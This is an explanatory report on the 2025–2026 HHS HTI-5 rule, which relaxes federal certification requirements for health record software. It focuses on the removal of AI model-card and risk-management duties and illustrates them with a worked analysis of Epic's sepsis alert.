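# The Trump administration's relaxation of federal safeguards on AI healthcare tools

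## What was reported in May 2026, and how federal rules reach health software

Doctors and nurses use electronic health record (EHR) software to keep patients' records, place orders and read alerts. The U.S. federal government influences this software through a certification program that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has run since 2010. In December 2025 HHS, under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., proposed cutting more than half of the program's requirements. The proposed cuts included two requirements that bear directly on patient safety, that developers disclose facts about certain AI tools in their software and that they test their designs with clinicians.

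On 13 May 2026, KFF Health News published Darius Tahir's *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*, which brought the dispute to general readers. KFF Health News is a nonprofit newsroom that lets other outlets republish its work. The Connecticut Hospital Association included the article in its news clips the same day, and POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, reprinted it on 18 May.

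Tahir began with AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinician's note. Hospitals across the country were installing them, and clinicians disagreed about the quality of the notes (a therapist at Kaiser Permanente complained of having to correct them). Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at MedStar Health, a hospital system based in Maryland, told Tahir that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribes at the federal level. Ratwani also feared that safeguards on health software in general would get weaker. The HHS proposal would end both the user testing and the AI transparency requirement, Tahir reported, although critics already thought the existing rules too weak for the new tools.

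Abridge, which makes the scribe that Kaiser Permanente uses, told Tahir that it broadly supported the proposal as a "necessary modernization". HHS declined to comment because the rule was still pending.

HHS released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed the AI disclosure requirement but kept much of the rest. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that HHS had preserved the basic privacy and security requirements and kept baselines for usability and quality management. The department removed 14 of the program's 60 requirements, after proposing to remove 34. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, wrote that it had "significantly scaled back" its approach. Even the developers' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the decision to abandon some of the proposals.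 The May article is therefore still accurate about the AI disclosures but partly out of date on everything else.

### Two kinds of AI tool

An AI scribe is software that listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. A predictive decision support tool is software trained on data to give clinicians a prediction, classification or recommendation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's essay on the final rule, gives two examples of such tools, a sepsis alert and a readmission risk score.

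Different rules apply to these products. The disclosure duty that HHS has now ended covered predictive decision support tools. Certified software had to show its users 31 facts about each such tool, and people in the field call this list a model card. A scribe that only writes up what was said in the room would ordinarily fall outside that duty. So the model card requirement mostly did not cover the scribes in Tahir's opening paragraphs even before HHS ended it, which fits Ratwani's remark that no federal safeguard had existed for them.

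Headlines about "AI healthcare tools" make it unclear which software the rules applied to, and summaries of the coverage make it less clear still. The testing requirement concerned the design of certified record software. But AONL's *AHA, clinicians worry about administration plans to relax AI safeguards*, a digest for nurse leaders, describes the threatened rules as requiring new AI products to undergo tests on actual users, then goes straight on to the failings of AI transcription. A nurse manager could easily conclude that the government used to test AI scribes and was about to stop. The model card duty also fell on developers of certified record software, so Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, was too broad when it earlier described the duty as falling on "AI companies" for tools used to treat patients.

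Tahir had a fair reason to cover scribes and record design in one article. A scribe's draft goes into the EHR, where the next doctor reads it alongside the medication list and the alerts, and a confusing screen makes a bad note harder to catch. But the October rule changed federal requirements for EHRs and their predictive tools, and what happened to scribes is a separate question.

### How a record system gets certified

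The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, sets the certification rules. Documents from late 2025 call it ASTP/ONC because its name then included the title Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy; the final rule restored the old name. Its authority dates to the HITECH Act of February 2009, which let the National Coordinator set up a program for "the voluntary certification" of health software. The steps below follow HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the text of the proposed rule.

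1. HHS adopts certification criteria by regulation. A criterion is one requirement that a product can meet, and 60 were in effect before the 2026 rule. Some concern clinical functions, such as keeping a list of a patient's implanted devices. Others concern security: Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, a certification firm's guide, names automatic time-outs and multi-factor authentication.
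2. A developer submits a product, or one part of a product, to a testing laboratory that ONC has authorized. The laboratory checks whether the software does what the chosen criteria demand.
3. A certification body, which also needs ONC's authorization, decides whether to issue the certificate.
4. The product goes on the Certified Health IT Product List, which anyone can search. In June 2025 the list held 707 active certifications.
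5. Surveillance follows. Certification bodies check that products still conform once customers are using them, and the public can see the results. Since a rule of October 2016 ONC can also review a product directly, order the developer to fix a fault, and suspend or terminate the certificate.

Developers do not have to meet every criterion. Only 35 products on the list were certified to send summaries with privacy tags, and 54 to exchange care plans. HHS took such low numbers as a sign that a criterion might not be worth keeping.

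A certificate also brings continuing duties, which Congress added in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. They include a ban on blocking the exchange of health information, formal statements of compliance, and "real world testing", in which developers report how certified functions perform in actual use. These reports can look more like usage statistics than safety checks. For 2024, Epic, one of the two largest vendors, reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications after receiving 135 million patient summaries from elsewhere. Those figures are decent evidence that clinicians use the function, but they don't show how often clinicians merged medication lists wrongly.

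*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) described certification as a sign that technology is "secure and functional", and most buyers probably see it that way. HHS complained in its proposal that people read too much into the security part. Some believed that developers had to carry out penetration tests, meaning staged attacks on their own software, when the criteria required only measures such as basic authentication and access rights that depend on a user's role. Buying certified software also does not prove that a hospital complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or earn it any leniency if it does not. HHS used these limits as an argument for dropping the security criteria. They could equally support stricter criteria, and HHS ultimately kept the basic requirements.

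### Why a voluntary program binds

Certification is voluntary, but vendors that want to sell to hospitals get it because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, ties payments to the use of certified EHR technology. Hospitals need certified technology to meet the requirements of Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, and those that fall short receive lower payments. Many clinicians also need it for a category of the same name in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts what Medicare pays them.

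ONC keeps a list of criteria that define a "Base EHR", and Medicare's definition of certified technology includes everything on it. When a criterion is added to the list, nearly every hospital therefore has to buy software that meets it. In 2015, HHS added a criterion for recording a patient's implanted devices. Ten years later, the function had spread widely enough for HHS to declare the goal achieved and propose dropping the criterion.

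The AI disclosure duty got its force in the same way. HHS created it as part of a new criterion on decision support in HTI-1, the first in a numbered series of rules titled "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a guide to that rule's deadlines, explains that the new criterion replaced an older one in the Base EHR on 1 January 2025. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to certify to it. A vendor could decline, but its product would then no longer qualify as a Base EHR, and its hospital customers would have a problem with Medicare. Tahir cited a 2022 study that found Epic and Oracle Health together held more than 70% of the hospital market, so a duty on a handful of companies reaches most hospital patients.

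This leverage is limited because Medicare's programs can require a provider to have a certified function without requiring anyone to use it. HHS made this point about security features, which some hospitals buy with their records software but don't use because they prefer another company's product. Clinicians likewise didn't have to open the model cards that the software had to provide.

### Proposals, final rules and enforcement discretion

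A proposed rule does not change existing requirements, which remain in force until a final rule takes effect. The agency first publishes the text it wants to adopt, explains its reasons and invites public comment. It then publishes a final rule, which responds to the comments and sets out the binding text and its effective date. The agency may adopt the whole proposal, cut it back or defer parts of it.

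HHS announced HTI-5, the proposed rule at issue here, on 22 December 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025). It published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 29 December, starting a 60-day comment period that closed at the end of February 2026. Tahir's article came out after the comment period closed but before HHS made its decision, so everything the article described as ending was still in force.

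The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by Congress's audit office. So the disclosure duty remained in force for two months after HHS announced its end. The final text, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), uses "super intelligence" as the new official term for AI, where the same passage in the proposal had "artificial intelligence".

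Agencies can also relax a rule more quickly through enforcement discretion, by announcing that they will not enforce a requirement that remains in the regulations. ONC did this twice in 2025 before it proposed HTI-5. On 29 April it reduced the usage statistics that developers were due to report to a single measure, and on 30 June it relaxed parts of real world testing. One aim of HTI-5, according to ONC's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program*, was to "permanently implement" such notices. That would make the changes harder to reverse, because a later administration can withdraw a notice by issuing another, whereas restoring a deleted requirement takes new rulemaking.

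Discretion can leave developers unsure what they are still required to do. Leigh Burchell, a vice president at the EHR developer Altera Digital Health and chair of the EHR Association, told Tahir that the plan for user testing was confusing. As Burchell read it, companies would still have to do the tests, which is the expensive part, but would stop reporting the results to the government. Elsewhere, Tahir's article describes the same requirement as "axed". The difference matters to nurses who have to use the software, and in May 2026 even a senior industry figure could not be certain which outcome HHS intended.

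### Dates

Sources date HTI-1 to either 2023 or 2024 because HHS finalized it in December 2023, but it was officially published in January 2024. *New and Revised Standards and Certification Criteria for Health IT Modules* (2023), an analysis by the health technology society HIMSS, is dated December 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | Congress passes the HITECH Act, the legal basis for voluntary certification |
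| 2010 | HHS adopts the first criteria and opens a temporary certification program |
| Obama years | HHS begins to encourage "user-centered design", in which developers try products on doctors and nurses |
| December 2023 | HHS finalizes HTI-1, which creates the AI disclosure duty |
| January 2025 | The disclosure duty is in force; on the 31st President Trump signs the deregulation order that HTI-5 carries out |
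| 22 December 2025 | HHS announces the HTI-5 proposal |
| February 2026 | The comment period closes |
| 13 May 2026 | KFF Health News publishes Tahir's article |
| 26 October 2026 | HHS releases the final rule |
| 28 December 2026 | Most of the rule takes effect, and the disclosure duty ends |

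## How the proposal of December 2025 became the rule of October 2026

In December 2025 HHS proposed to remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, revise seven and leave 19 unchanged. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. HHS kept 20 criteria that it had proposed to remove.

The proposal was more sweeping than it appears from those numbers. According to Drummond Group, the 19 untouched criteria included everything HHS had adopted in HTI-4, a rule of August 2025. ONC lists six new criteria from that rule, which cover tasks such as showing a doctor what a drug will cost the patient and asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The proposal would therefore have left only 13 of the program's older criteria unchanged. However, one of the 34 had already expired on 1 January 2025. It was the old criterion on clinical decision support, which the AI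 disclosure criterion replaced. The final rule still has a heading for the expired criterion, so the 14 removals probably include one that makes no practical difference.

This is how the main patient safeguards fared:

| Safeguard | Proposal, December 2025 | Position after the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure (model cards) | End the requirement | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| User testing (safety-enhanced design) | Remove the criterion | A baseline for usability stays |
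| Privacy and security | Remove all 13 criteria | Requirements stay |
| Field testing ("real world testing") | Cut back plans and results reports | The law still requires testing; a 2025 notice waives plans and most reports until the end of 2026 at the latest |
| Information blocking | Remove one exception, change others and revise two definitions | HHS deferred its decision |

### How big the retreat was

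HHS retreated from its proposal mostly by keeping privacy and security requirements. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reported that it kept all of them, while Pennic mentioned only the basic ones. If Gayed is right, these requirements account for 13 of the 20 criteria that HHS had proposed to remove but kept. Of the other 21 criteria it had proposed to remove, HHS removed 14, or two thirds.

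Gayed argued that the drop from 34 to 14 does not make the deregulation weaker, and the savings estimates give this some support. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets information blocking certification cuts in new rule* put the proposal's expected savings at $1.53 billion, and Pennic put the final rule's at $1.55 billion. If HHS calculated both figures the same way, the spared criteria were costing developers very little. Landi also wrote that the final rule "retains most of the core objectives" of the proposal, although it stops short of the planned overhaul. But Gayed was writing for investors and suggesting a stock, and a rule can save developers the same amount while leaving patients much better protected.

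Counting removals also misses the most important change for AI. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which lists what HHS planned for each criterion, marks decision support for revision because HHS wanted to keep the criterion but take out the model cards. The end of AI disclosure is therefore not among the 34 proposed removals, and a reader who knows only that the number fell to 14 could easily assume that HHS had also scaled back its plans for AI.

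The proposal and the final rule each contain seven revisions, but probably not the same seven, because the proposal would have revised the criterion on patient demographics and the final rule has no section on it.

### The argument about duplication

Many of the removals outside security rest on the claim that newer requirements already serve the same purpose. These use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides a medical record into small pieces, such as one observation or one prescription request. Other programs can request those pieces through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for programs to exchange data. HHS first required FHIR-based APIs in a May 2020 rule, and developers eventually had until the end of 2022 to supply them.

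According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, this was supposed to make older criteria unnecessary. A federal list called the United States Core Data for Interoperability specifies the data certified systems must make available, and FHIR specifies the format. Separate criteria for care plans, family health history and implanted devices look redundant because the API criteria already cover the exchange of that information.

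This seems right for exchanging information but less convincing for recording it. A system could send a care plan to another hospital without trouble and still give nurses a poor screen for writing one. HHS described the criteria it wanted to cut as "functionality-oriented", which is fair, and clinicians use those functions. It is uncertain whether the market will keep supplying them without a federal requirement, though the function for implanted devices had become common before HHS proposed to drop its criterion.

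The final rule repeats much of the proposal's language. In both, HHS promised to "aggressively reduce and remove" older criteria, although the final rule removes fewer than half as many as HHS had proposed. HHS also changed "duplicative and unnecessary" requirements to "burdensome and unnecessary" ones, which is a weaker claim because a requirement can be a burden without duplicating anything.

### The 13 privacy and security criteria

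The duplication argument was at its weakest for security. FHIR works with common web security methods, which protect the connection when one program asks another for data. They do nothing about a nurse's workstation that someone has left logged in, or an employee who looks up a neighbor's test results. The 13 criteria that HHS proposed to remove deal with problems like these:

- **Access.** The software must confirm each user's identity and limit what that user can see and do. It must also cut off access after a period of inactivity, and let designated staff reach records in an emergency. (Three criteria.)
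- **Audit logs.** The software must record who did what with health information, protect the log from tampering, and let a hospital produce reports from it. (Three criteria.)
- **Storage and transmission.** If software leaves health data on a laptop or phone, it must encrypt the data. It must also be able to make a secure connection to another system and detect whether information changed on the way. (Three criteria.)
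- **Corrections and disclosures.** When a patient asks for a correction, staff must be able to attach it to the record, or attach the request and the refusal. Another criterion covers keeping an account of disclosures. (Two criteria.)
- **Log-in details.** These criteria cover encrypting stored passwords and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. (Two criteria.)

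A product may not need to meet all 13 criteria, because the set depends on what else it does. For two of them, password encryption and multi-factor authentication, a developer only has to state formally whether its product has the feature, and it can answer no and still get its certificate. These public answers are useful to buyers, but certification does not prove that a hospital's records system uses multi-factor authentication.

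The National Law Review analysis said that HHS's choice of these criteria did not mean it cared less about protecting health information. HHS argued that certification proves little and that some hospitals prefer other companies' security products. Both points may be true, but hospitals would still need software that lets them protect their records, because HIPAA makes them responsible for doing so. If a vendor left out a usable audit log, a hospital would have a harder time meeting that legal duty.

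This was probably not very likely at the large vendors, whose customers would complain at once. The risk seems greater with new and cheap products, which HHS hoped to attract by lowering the cost of entry. It also seems greater for small and rural providers. A big hospital system can write security features into a contract and pay its own staff to check them, while a rural clinic with no security specialist may have little besides the certificate to rely on.

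The plan would also have given hospitals only about 60 days from publication to work out which protections they needed to ask for by name. ONC's chart showed all 13 criteria ending on the day the rule took effect, whereas ten other removals, including the one for family health history, would not have taken effect until 1 January 2027.

### The decision HHS put off

Information blocking means doing something likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires it or an official exception covers it. The ban on information blocking applies to developers of certified software, networks that exchange health data, and healthcare providers.

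Most arguments are about the exceptions, since a developer that refuses a request will usually say that one of them applies. One exception covers infeasible requests and includes a condition for cases where a third party wants to modify data in the record. Another concerns how a data holder fulfills a request. HHS said in the proposal that it wanted to address "reported misuse and abuse" of the definitions and exceptions. It planned to revise the definitions of "access" and "use", change the conditions of both of these exceptions, and remove an exception specific to TEFCA, the federally backed framework for exchanging records nationwide.

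Most of HTI-5 took duties away from developers, but these changes would have made it harder for them to refuse requests for data. HHS argued that they would help providers use outside software with their EHRs. That matters for AI tools such as scribes, because a scribe from another company is much more useful if it can put its draft straight into the record.

HHS did not finalize any of the proposed changes to the information blocking rules, which are in Part 171 of the health information technology regulations. The final rule amends only Part 170, on certification, and Part 172, on TEFCA, where it restores ONC's old name. The ban on information blocking and its exceptions therefore remain unchanged.

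The EHR Association was pleased, and its chair, Burchell, said that ONC "took seriously issues we had raised" and had deferred the changes to allow more time. The developers it represents got relief from many certification duties and, for now, avoided the part of the proposal most likely to constrain them. The association's objections may still be sound, since a company that holds medical records has good reasons to be careful about who can alter them. It also has commercial reasons to keep competitors out, and refusing to let others alter the records can serve both purposes.

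### What developers could stop doing early

Some of the relief reached developers well before the final rule. The two notices of April and June 2025 described earlier were part of a set of six. All six came out before HHS announced its proposal, and several stayed in effect while it was pending. ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025) set out the following:

| Date in 2025 | What ONC chose not to enforce | How long the notice lasts |
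|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Ability to record sexual orientation, gender identity, pronouns and the name a patient uses | Twelve months, or until a new rule |
| 29 April | Six of the seven usage measures that developers would have had to report | Until a new rule |
| 30 June | Field-testing plans for 2026 and most results reports for 2025 | 31 December 2026, or until a new rule |
| 31 July | Particular technical standards for reporting cases of disease to public health agencies | 31 December 2026, or until a new rule |
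| 24 November | The October deadline for developers' statements of compliance | Through 31 December 2025 |
| 24 November | Updates to 15 criteria, due on 1 January 2026 | Through 28 February 2026 |

The March notice carried out a presidential order on "gender ideology". The next three cited the deregulation order of January 2025. The two in November were issued because a lapse in government funding from 1 October to 12 November took ONC's website and testing tools offline.

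ONC's reasoning in April 2025 was partly about accounting. Developers had to start collecting data in 2026 for reports that would begin in July 2027, so they would soon have had to pay to build the software. Under guidance from the White House budget office, an agency that removes a requirement cannot count money companies have already spent on it as a saving. By acting early, ONC spared developers the expense and could still count it as a saving from a future rule.

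The June notice on field testing mostly waived paperwork, namely the plans and the reports. Developers still had to test, because that duty comes from the Cures Act and ONC cannot waive a statute by posting a notice. ONC also still expected results for 2025 from developers certified to the API criteria. But outsiders learn about field tests from the published plans and reports, so a hospital comparing two products has less information even if both developers tested as carefully as before.

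Similarly, under the July notice, developers' software still had to recognize a reportable case of disease, create a report, send it and process the reply, but it did not have to use either of the two technical formats that HTI-1 had specified.

After the November extension, developers had until 28 February 2026 to update features covered by 15 criteria. In December, HHS proposed deleting seven of those criteria, including care plans and family health history. Developers still had to finish updating those seven features by the deadline, which fell the day after public comments closed.

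None of the six notices suspended the requirements for model cards or for testing designs on clinicians. The decision support criterion was among the 15 in the November extension, but the extra two months applied only to updates due on 1 January 2026. The disclosure duty had already been in force for a year, so a company that dropped its model cards in early 2026 would have broken a requirement that ONC had not said it would overlook. Drummond Group advised developers not to remove existing features in anticipation of the final rule.

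### When the changes take effect

Most of the final rule, which begins at page 67916 of volume 91 of the Federal Register, takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to GAO, "amendatory instructions 7, 10, and 12" take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendatory instructions are the numbered directions at the end of a rule for changing the text of the regulations. The proposal scheduled ten removals and one revision for 1 January. The revision was to the criterion on sending patient summaries between providers. The three delayed instructions probably carry out whichever of those changes the final rule kept.

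As of 6 December 2026, none of the rule's changes had taken effect. Developers still had to give their customers model cards, and their only relief came from the 2025 notices. Two of those notices, on field testing and disease reporting, expire no later than 31 December, three days after the rule takes effect.

In its report on the rule, dated 16 November, GAO checked whether HHS had followed the required procedural steps. It did not test whether the rule would save money or keep patients safe. The report's summary states that GAO "found" that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation, but the letter underneath attributes the same words to HHS.

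GAO sent the report to the leaders of the Senate and House committees that oversee health policy, as the law requires for any "major" rule. Congress can cancel such a rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto the resolution. Because HTI-5 carries out President Trump's order, opponents would realistically need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

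### First reactions and what HHS plans next

On the day of release, Burchell said that the EHR Association was "still evaluating" the text. She welcomed several of the adjustments to certification. Of the abandoned proposals that had worried the association, she mentioned only information blocking. Still, the companies HHS meant to help did not want everything it offered, possibly because a shared federal baseline can spare a vendor from having to satisfy each hospital's separate list of demands.

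HHS presents the rule as a first step. When it announced the proposal, Tom Keane, the National Coordinator, said it would "enable American innovation through artificial intelligence", according to ONC. In the final rule, HHS describes the removals as clearing space for new requirements based on FHIR. It wants future APIs to work faster and with more automation, cover more kinds of data, and "move beyond read-only interactions". That last aim could matter a great deal for safety, because a program that can write to a record, rather than only read it and give a doctor bad advice, can put its mistake in the chart, where the next clinician may take it as fact.

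## The AI model card requirement and its removal

Developers of certified software must provide a model card for their predictive tools and manage the tools' risks. Both duties belong to the "decision support interventions" criterion, which ONC (2024) adopted in HTI-1. People in the field often call it (b)(11), after its place in section 170.315 of the health information technology regulations. HTI-5 removes both duties.

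### Which tools needed a card

Decision support means the alerts, reminders and scores that health record software gives clinicians while they work. In HTI-1, ONC divided it into evidence-based tools, which apply rules people have written from research or clinical guidelines, and predictive tools, which rely on models trained on data. The predictive category included tools that produce an evaluation or analysis as well as those that predict, classify or recommend.

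Both evidence-based and predictive tools can warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals have long used a checklist that flags patients with at least two of four signs, including fever and a fast heartbeat. Software that applies this checklist is evidence-based. If a developer instead sets the weight of each sign by fitting a statistical model to thousands of old patient records, the tool is predictive, whether the model is a simple regression formula or a large neural network. An AI scribe may also count, depending on what it does beyond writing up the visit.

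Developers had to give 13 facts about each evidence-based tool, including a citation for the research behind it, and 31 about each predictive tool.

### The 31 entries

ONC's guide for developers, *Decision support interventions*, sets out the full list in nine groups:

| Group | Entries | What the developer had to state | Could the developer answer "not available"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who made the tool, who paid for it, what value it produces and what type of output that is | No |
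| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | No |
| Warnings | 2 | Tasks, settings and populations to avoid; known risks and limits | No |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Which patients the data included and excluded, which of nine demographic and social variables the tool uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant to the setting | No |
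| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias | No |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool underwent testing on other data, who did it, on which patients and how | Yes, for all four |
| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own test data, the same on outside data, and any studies of outcomes such as deaths | Yes, for the last three |
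| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks validity and fairness, and the results on local data | Yes, for the two local results |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Yes, for both |

Developers had to answer 20 of the entries and could mark the other 11 as not available. Those 11 included every result from tests on data other than the developer's own, so a company that had never tested its tool on another hospital's patients could still produce a card that met the rule. However, a row of "not available" under external validation is still a useful warning to a buyer.

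A bigger weakness is that the criterion set no minimum for accuracy, so a poor tool could have a fully compliant card. It also did not specify how to measure accuracy. A developer could choose whichever measure of validity made its tool look best, and two companies selling rival sepsis alerts could report figures that a hospital had no way to compare.

At least nine of the 31 entries concern fairness or the demographic makeup of the data. These entries had political as well as clinical origins. In HTI-1, ONC had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity, which addressed bias in AI, and one on the risks of AI. President Trump revoked both orders on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after the cards became compulsory.

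### Who filled in the cards and who could read them

Developers of certified software had to fill in a card for each predictive tool they supplied as part of their product. The regulation uses the word "supplied", so the requirement also covered models that a developer licensed from another company and sold inside its own record system.

Many hospitals also run tools that they bought from outside companies or that their own staff built. The vendor had to provide only a blank form for these tools, where designated staff could record the 31 facts, change them and add others. Nobody had to fill it in. A hospital could ask the outside company for the answers, but the company could refuse.

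The vendor had to write the cards for its own tools in plain language, keep the entries complete and up to date, and open them to "a limited set of identified users". Pennic describes the requirement as a display for clinicians at the point of care, but a vendor could comply with a page that only a hospital's pharmacists and software specialists could open, and no doctor had to see a card when an alert went off. This matters because ONC's main argument for abolishing the cards was about busy clinicians.

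HHS did not require developers to make the cards public. A hospital could read the cards for the tools in its own system, but an independent researcher would have needed cooperation from hospitals or vendors to collect every vendor's cards and check how complete they were.

### Managing the risks

The cards described a tool. Under the risk management duty, developers also had to look for faults and do something about them. For each predictive tool it supplied, a developer had to take these steps:

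1. Analyze possible risks and harms under eight headings: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.
2. Apply practices to reduce the risks it found.
3. Set policies and controls for governance, including how it acquired, managed and used data.

Some of the headings overlap. Roughly, a valid tool gives right answers, a reliable one gives them consistently, and a robust one keeps giving them when conditions change. A sepsis model that does well on average could still lack robustness, for example if it treats a missing lab result as a normal one. A tool is intelligible if its users can make sense of its output, so that a nurse who sees a score of 7, for example, knows whether it is alarming.

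Developers had to publish a summary of these practices at a public web address. They also had to continually review the practices and the card entries and update them where necessary. But ONC let them choose the method, and a company could write a short, general summary without disclosing how any particular model had performed.

Pennic says the duty involves federal certification audits of "ongoing model drift monitoring". Drift is the loss of accuracy that can occur when patients, treatments or record-keeping change after a model has been trained. The risk management paragraph doesn't mention drift. A developer would find it hard to keep analyzing validity and reliability without looking for drift, but HHS never set a test that a drifting model would fail.

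### What HTI-5 deletes and what it leaves

Pennic lists four deletions:

- Paragraph (iv) of (b)(11), which contains the lists of facts.
- Paragraph (v), under which staff can read, record and change them.
- Paragraph (vi), on risk management.
- Section 170.402(b)(4), under which developers keep the facts and the risk practices up to date.

The requirements HHS left unchanged mostly concern how decision support functions. Certified software must still show alerts while the user is working in it, and must let designated staff configure those alerts by role and switch on both evidence-based and predictive tools. Clinicians must be able to leave feedback on evidence-based alerts, and the hospital must be able to export that feedback along with the user, the date and the action taken. HTI-1 never required these feedback functions for predictive tools. A vendor that wants this certificate will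 still have to support predictive AI, but it won't have to tell the hospital how the AI works or how well it performs.

The deletion of paragraph (iv) also affects software with no AI in it, because that paragraph includes the 13 facts about evidence-based tools. ONC had required certified software to show the source or citation for such alerts since 2012. The reasons HHS gave for the deletion were mostly about AI. A doctor who doubts a guideline-based reminder can use the citation to check it, and the citation seems easy to provide, so this looks like a loss that had little to do with the main dispute.

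HHS also proposed to narrow the requirement that developers' software support predictive tools that use any item on the federal list of health data. Developers had complained that the list included phone numbers, and HHS agreed that few models would ever need one. The requirement would be limited to eight kinds of data, such as diagnoses, medications and lab results, plus clinical notes and treatment plans. Another edit would remove a reference to checks for dangerous drug combinations and drug allergies. HHS kept a separate criterion that covers interaction checks when a clinician orders a drug, so this edit is less serious than it sounds.

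### A worked example: the sepsis alert

Epic's sepsis model is probably the best-known predictive tool that hospitals adopted widely before outsiders had tested it. Epic developed the original version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model repeatedly calculates a score for each patient, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

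*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

The usual measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation for customers gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

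To estimate how many alerts a nurse will get and how many of them will be right, a hospital needs three numbers that an AUC does not provide. Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, was 33% at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, was 83%. Prevalence, the share of all patients who have sepsis, was about 6.6%.

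Consider 1,000 hospitalizations. About 66 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or 22. The other 934 don't have sepsis, but the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or 159. That makes 181 patients with alerts, of whom 22 have sepsis. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

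With the Michigan figures, this is 0.022 ÷ (0.022 + 0.159), or about 12%, so roughly one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

The result depends heavily on where the hospital uses the tool. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they may not, the numbers per 1,000 patients would be:

| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
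|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as on a low-risk ward | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 6.6%, as at Michigan | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 20%, as in a high-risk unit | 66 | 136 | 33% |

Some of the false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. Even a model that caught 80% of cases, with the same specificity as Epic's, would be right in only about a quarter of its alerts at Michigan. A hospital may reasonably accept that for a condition that can kill quickly, but it is harder to accept if clinicians already know about most of the patients the model catches. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, and Wong and colleagues found only 183 flagged patients who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Staff therefore got a warning they clearly needed in about one in 38 of the hospitalizations with alerts.

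Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital before judging it, and later changed the model considerably. In October 2022, Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT that Epic had revised the data the model uses and adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before relying on it. The 2021 figures therefore come from an old version at one institution and don't measure the accuracy of Epic's current product, but they are still a good test of what a model card could have done.

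### What a card would have added

If a hospital committee had received a card for the original model, it could have seen that the training data came from three health systems and were several years old, and asked how similar those patients were to its own. The entries on external validation would have been more useful than this information, because Epic would have had to describe an independent test or admit that it had none to show. An admission would have given the committee good reason to test the model itself before turning on the alert.

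The main performance entry might have made things worse. Developers had to report validity on their own test data, where models usually score highest, but could mark results on outside data as not available. A committee could easily have seen Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 with no outside results for comparison. Epic's customers already had those figures, so they would have learned nothing new from this entry.

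The model card had no entry for some important facts. Developers did not have to report sensitivity and specificity at the recommended threshold, so a committee might not have been able to do the calculation above. They also did not have to explain how they had decided which patients in the training data had sepsis, even though Epic later changed its definition. The only inputs they had to disclose were the nine demographic and social variables. A developer would not have to disclose that a model used a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, even though such a model would partly be predicting something the doctor already suspected.

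The local entries could have done the most good, but only if hospitals tested the model themselves. A hospital could have run it for three months without showing anyone the alerts, then recorded the results on the card for the next committee to read. HTI-1 required the software to provide space for those results, but it didn't require the test or give hospitals the staff to run it.

So a card would have helped a careful hospital to ask better questions, and would probably have done little for a careless one.

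### Whether anyone read them

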